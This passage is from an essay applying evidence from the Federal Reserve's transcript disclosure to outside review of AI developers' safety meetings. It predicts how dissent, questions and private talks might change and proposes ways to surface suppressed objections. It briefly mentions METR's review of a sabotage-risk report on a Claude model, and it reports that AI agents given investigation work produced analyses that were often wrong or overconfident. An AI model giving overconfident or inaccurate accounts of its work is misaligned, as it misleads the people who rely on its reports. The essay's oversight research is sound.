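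It also matters whether the expert reads the material personally. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong or overconfident, Mother Jones reported. An employee who expects such agents to do the reading has less reason to hope that a subtle objection will earn credit.

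### What an employee stands to lose

FOMC members worried mainly about how they would look to strangers years later. At the 10 per cent yearly discount used in the earlier comparison of delays, a loss of reputation after six months counts for 95 per cent of an immediate one, while a loss after five years counts for 59 per cent. On this assumption, reputation matters about 1.6 times as much if the record is read after six months instead of five years, which strengthens the incentives both to prepare and to conform.

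News about AI decisions can come out even sooner. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. That announcement disclosed a result, but former employees can quickly reveal conversations too. By late November, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, had publicly described his last week there. He wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that none of the colleagues he asked had a good answer for why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

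A manager poses a different threat, which exists even without outside readers, because a manager who attends a meeting hears the objections directly. But an objection can cost the company more if outsiders read it. If an employee writes that a model is unsafe and the company releases it anyway, the message may later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. A manager who would have tolerated the objection in private may then resent seeing it in writing. Employees who own shares in the company also have money at stake, whereas FOMC members own no part of the Fed.

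Recent events at OpenAI give staff some reason to be careful. The company fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. He notes that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from speaking to the new evaluators. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings exposed the risks of letting companies supervise themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral observer, but the fear that he is right could be enough to keep employees from speaking.

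OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises protection from retaliation to people who raise concerns in good faith, and expects them to use approved channels. In 2024 Sam Altman apologised for exit documents that had threatened departing employees' vested equity. How much these assurances reduce fear of retaliation depends on whether employees believe them. An outside evaluator could ask employees about this if they were free to answer.

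A written record can also encourage objections. If a model later causes serious harm, the employee who warned against releasing it will look much better than colleagues who said nothing. Some safety researchers may care more about their standing with other safety researchers than with their employer, and an objection could help them find their next job. Reviewers might then see more dissent, some of it from people protecting themselves against blame. At the Fed, by contrast, a lone forecaster who turned out to be wrong had little to gain from speaking up.

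The chat messages make all these changes harder to isolate. Most FOMC members did not know until 1993 that a record existed. Employees of AI developers already know that the company stores their messages and that a court might order the company to release them. Evaluators are new readers of an existing record, so their arrival should have a smaller effect than the Fed's sudden disclosure did. The effect will also be harder to measure, because researchers will not have a long record of what staff said when they felt sure nobody would ever look.

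### The case against using the comparison

Sceptics can fairly object that no AI developer has done anything like what the Fed did. The Fed released transcripts of whole meetings to the public, whereas OpenAI has let a few chosen organisations inspect selected models and documents for a few weeks or months. We may learn very little about OpenAI's arrangement from a study of the Fed's transcripts.

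The Fed evidence is also narrow. Its most careful comparison follows 19 people under one chairman, and not all of the findings held up in further checks. Those 19 people had a familiar task and decades of data to draw on, whereas AI safety reviewers have to judge new systems that may behave differently after release, in a company that earns money from releasing them.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee may be a better model than the FOMC for an AI developer's safety review. Like a safety review, it discusses unlikely disasters, and Warsh advised against publishing those discussions. Hospital reviews of medical errors might be closer still, because participants also have to think about their employers and lawsuits.

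The objection becomes stronger when we try to correct for the differences between the Fed and AI developers. Some differences should increase the pressure to conform and others should reduce it, and nobody knows how large any of these effects is. A writer could use the Fed's history to support almost any prediction about AI developers by choosing which differences to emphasise, so the comparison is no better than guessing.

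This is a good reason not to apply the Fed's figures to AI companies, for example by expecting new employees to ask half as many questions because new Fed presidents did. It is also a good reason to doubt any claim about whether better preparation would outweigh lost candour, since that balance was uncertain even at the Fed.

The objection is weaker against the ideas behind the evidence, because they do not depend on central banking. Fehrler and Hughes found the same caution in a laboratory, among people who were not setting interest rates and had no careers at stake. The reasoning about reputation applies wherever people care what a reader will conclude about them. At an AI developer, that reader might be an evaluator, a manager or a plaintiff's lawyer, and each would reward different behaviour. Anyone making predictions from the Fed's experience therefore needs to specify who will read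 the record and what that reader can do to the speaker.

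## What the findings predict for AI safety meetings

If an AI developer keeps a record of who says what in its safety reviews and lets outsiders read it, the Fed's history suggests five ways those meetings might change. All five are inferences from one committee that sets interest rates, and a developer's experience could easily contradict them. The committee was closer to a safety review than its voting rules suggest, though, because under Greenspan, according to Hansen and colleagues, it worked rather like an advisory committee with a single decision-maker.

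The predictions apply only if participants know that the record names them and expect an outsider to read it.

### Five predictions and how to check them

| Prediction | FOMC finding behind it | Support at the Fed | What a reviewer could measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared evidence becomes longer and more numerical | Members quoted 53 per cent more numbers in the economic discussion, with a larger rise among newer members | Moderate | New test results in each safety paper, as well as its length | Papers with no more new results than before |
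| People ask fewer questions and reply to one another less when they discuss release | In the policy discussion, questions fell by 29 per cent and statements by 16 per cent | Good | Questions and changes of speaker per hour | As many exchanges as before |
| Recorded objections fall most among newer or junior staff | Newer members became more cautious than veterans, but a direct count of dissent showed no clear difference | Moderate for caution, weak for dissent | Objections per person, by seniority | An equal or larger fall among senior staff |
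| Argument moves into unrecorded talks among people who can easily meet | Governors' dissent fell further than presidents' | Weak | Private meetings and calls in the week before a review | No increase in such talks, or the same fall in objections among remote staff |
| Records show more unanimity, which reveals less about real agreement | Voiced dissents fell by 44 per cent | Weak | Objections in the record compared with those people report in private | Recorded and private objections fall together |

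The length of a safety paper is a poor measure of preparation, since a team can add pages without running a new test. Even at the Fed, length clearly increased only in the policy discussion. A reviewer would learn more by counting the new results and how many of them are evidence against release.

A review by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides some direct evidence on this prediction. METR reviewed drafts of a pilot risk report by Anthropic and obtained further unpublished evidence, some in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. An outside reader therefore changed what the company wrote, but partly by asking for more, whereas Fed members seem to have prepared more for readers who could not question them.

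METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. If report writers start to anticipate their reviewers, and the reviewers stay equally demanding, each report should draw fewer questions than the last. These reviews concern written reports, so they don't show how people behave in meetings.

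The second prediction has the best support at the Fed, though the result depends on the measure. Gardner and Woolley found that publication had no lasting effect on how often the speaker changed. Hansen and colleagues point out that the same study recorded fewer speakers per 100 words in the years around 1993. A reviewer also needs the same kind of record from before and after the review begins. If a company replaces handwritten notes with automatic transcription just as the reviewers arrive, it will record more questions even if the meetings haven't changed.

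Years of service may be the wrong measure of seniority for the third prediction. Hansen and colleagues compared members 20 years apart in experience, but OpenAI was founded in 2015, so nobody has worked there that long. If the effect grew in proportion to the gap in experience, a five-year gap would reduce newer members' questions by about 13 per cent relative to veterans', compared with 52 per cent for a 20-year gap. Rank or reputation outside the company is probably a better guide to who has the most to prove.

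A move to private talks is the hardest of these changes to measure, but there is some evidence for it outside central banking. Swank and colleagues cite research on the European Union's Council of Ministers, which used subsidiary committees to keep disagreements from becoming public. AI developers might also bring more discussions under legal privilege. METR now has six people working inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's, but they cannot see legally privileged material, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Inviting a lawyer to a meeting does not automatically make the discussion privileged, but the company may claim it is. A reviewer could count those claims as well as the private meetings.

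The evidence is most mixed for the last prediction, because Meade and Stasavage found less dissent after publication and Gardner and Woolley did not. The laboratory results of Fehrler and Hughes make the prediction more plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how large the effect would be in a company.

Objections may also become less common because the decisions get easier. Swank and colleagues checked for this at the Fed and concluded that policy had not become simpler. The committee changed interest rates 10 times in 1994–97, up from 5 in 1989–92, and departed from its own earlier signals at 8 meetings, up from 5. Their conclusion is debatable, because a rate change can be an easy decision, but the check is worth copying. At an AI developer, a reviewer could count the reviews in which a model came close to a danger threshold or the tests gave conflicting results.

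### An illustration: detecting a fall in objections

The FOMC's voting members dissented an average of 1.5 times per meeting in 1989–92 and 0.84 times in 1994–97. If an AI company held 12 safety reviews before outsiders gained access and 12 afterwards, and people objected at those same rates, it could expect about 18 objections in the first set and 10 in the second.

If objections are independent, the standard error of the gap, a measure of its random variation, is the square root of 18 + 10, or about 5.3. The gap of 8 is about 1.5 standard errors. Even if nothing had changed, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly one time in five. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the reviewer would need about 43 reviews before the change and 43 after.

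Even that is optimistic, because objections tend to cluster. If the FOMC's voiced dissents had been independent, about 6 of the 32 earlier meetings and fewer than 2 of the 32 later ones should have had three or more. The actual numbers were 9 and 4, according to Swank and colleagues. If clustering doubled the variance, the reviewer would need about 85 reviews on each side of the change. So if a company reports no significant fall in objections after a year, that is very weak evidence that objections haven't fallen.

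More frequent events are easier to study. Before November 1993, each FOMC member asked about 1.4 questions in a typical policy discussion. That average then fell by 29 per cent. At those rates, ten people would ask about 167 questions in the first 12 reviews and 118 in the next 12, a gap of nearly three standard errors if questions are independent. Questions also cluster, since one answer often prompts another question, but a reviewer with only a year of records should probably start with questions.

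### An illustration: reading a record without dissent

Suppose that in half of a company's reviews, one person present privately thinks the model should not be released, and that this person says so 60 per cent of the time. In 100 reviews, 50 will have no objector, 30 will have one who speaks up and 20 will have one who keeps quiet. The record will contain no dissent in 70 reviews, and 20 of those (29 per cent) will have had a silent objector.

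If outsiders start to read the record and the probability of speaking up falls to 0.34, the same proportional fall as in the FOMC's voiced dissents, 17 of the 50 objectors will speak and 33 will keep quiet. The record will contain no dissent in 83 reviews, and 33 of those, or 40 per cent, will have a hidden objector. Unanimous records will therefore be more common and weaker evidence that everyone agreed.

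The starting figures are invented. The second case also assumes that publication caused the whole fall in the FOMC's voiced dissents, which is far from certain, so the real change could be much smaller. But the calculation is a reason not to treat a rise in unanimity as a sign that staff have become more confident in the company's models.

### Writing down views before the meeting

Each participant could write an assessment before seeing anyone else's. None of the FOMC studies tested this, but they offer some indirect support, because the signs of extra preparation appeared mainly in the discussion for which members had prepared separately. Swank and colleagues' model adds theoretical support, because its members do best by telling the truth when they report without conferring.

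The argument is weaker when everyone expects the same answer. Suppose participants start out 90 per cent sure that a model is safe, and each person's own reading of the test results is right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who reads the results as a sign of danger should put the chance that the model is unsafe at only 25 per cent, and the chance that any one colleague reads the results the same way at only 37.5 per cent. Anyone who mainly wants to match colleagues will therefore write "safe", even when working alone. The company could reduce this pressure by asking for a probability and the strongest evidence against release instead of a verdict.

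Written assessments will become a formality if people confer before writing them or copy the staff paper's conclusion. A reviewer can check for this by looking at how much the assessments differ and how often people change their minds during the meeting.

### Letting junior staff speak first

The case for this order is also theoretical, but we can adapt the earlier example of two committee members to show how it works. Outsiders still judge people only by whether they agree, but now they think a senior researcher is 80 per cent likely to be able and a junior one 20 per cent.

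| | Reputation beforehand | If they agree | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researcher | 80% | 83% | 76% |
| Junior researcher | 20% | 31% | 5% |

Disagreeing instead of agreeing lowers the junior researcher's reputation by 26 points but the senior researcher's by only 7. The junior researcher therefore has a strong reason to echo the senior one if the senior one speaks first. If the junior researcher speaks first, there is nobody to echo, and the senior researcher can then disagree while losing little reputation.

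The Fed's record is consistent with this argument but doesn't test it. Newer members became more cautious in the discussion where Greenspan spoke first, but they were also less able to prepare for it, so the speaking order may not have been the reason.

Having junior staff speak first will make no difference if they already know what the chief executive wants, for example because the executive spent the previous day calling colleagues. A reviewer could check how often the final recommendation takes up a concern that only junior staff raised.

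### Appointing a challenger

A company can also make it someone's job to argue against release. If everyone knows that a person was told to object, others can't infer anything about that person's ability or loyalty from the objection, so objecting should be less risky. This could matter a good deal, since Howes and colleagues found that FOMC members who dissented had much less influence at later meetings. But others may dismiss the objection because the person was only doing a job.

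Anthropic may already have something like a standing challenger. It produced what it calls an Alignment Stress-Testing review of its report on Opus 4.6 and gave METR a draft. The evidence for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again included a draft of an internal review, as well as five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. A company can evidently commission criticism of its own work and let outsiders read it, but METR's access to the drafts does not show whether such criticism changes decisions.

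This measure fails if the challenger raises the same points each time and always loses, while everyone else feels excused from objecting. A reviewer could check for this by counting how often a challenge led to a new test, a stronger safeguard or a delay, and by noting whether other people still raised their own objections. The reviewer could also compare the draft challenge with the final version to see whether anyone had softened it.

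### Interviewing the people who were there

Interviews are the best-supported way to learn what a record leaves out. Meyer, for example, described Greenspan's private visits to governors. A reviewer who reads only the minutes of a safety meeting could miss similar conversations.

METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, Reuters reported in October 2026. It suggests investigating incidents with both transcripts and employee interviews, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with METR's staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to a TechCrunch report recounted in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

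In the earlier illustration, after outsiders began to read the record, there was a 40 per cent chance that a record without dissent concealed a silent objector. Suppose a reviewer then interviews everyone and hears no objection. If a silent objector would confide in the reviewer 70 per cent of the time, the chance that there is one falls to about 17 per cent. If the fear that kept people quiet in the meeting means an objector would confide only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 32 per cent. Interviews are therefore much more informative when employees feel safe speaking to the reviewer.

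The companies' terms could undermine that. Developers and evaluators have discussed having employees watch the outside teams at work to protect trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. An employee is unlikely to admit to suppressing an objection with a colleague from management in the room. Apollo also faces limits on publishing what OpenAI employees tell it, according to Mowshowitz. If OpenAI won't confirm that an employee had a private doubt, Apollo will struggle to establish it independently, because the only evidence is often that employee's own account.

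Interviews can also become a formality if managers choose who takes part and staff rehearse their answers. The reviewer should choose whom to interview, or interview everyone if the group is small, and ask each person privately whether they had a concern they did not raise. Publishing only the number who said yes would give them some protection, though in a group of six, colleagues may still guess who they were.

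A developer that reviews many minor releases could test some of these measures experimentally. It could draw lots to decide which reviews begin with written assessments, then have an outside interviewer ask the participants whether they held anything back. Random selection would make it unlikely that a change of management or a new generation of models explained any difference. A clear answer would probably take dozens of reviews, and the company would have to let the interviewer publish the results even if they were disappointing.
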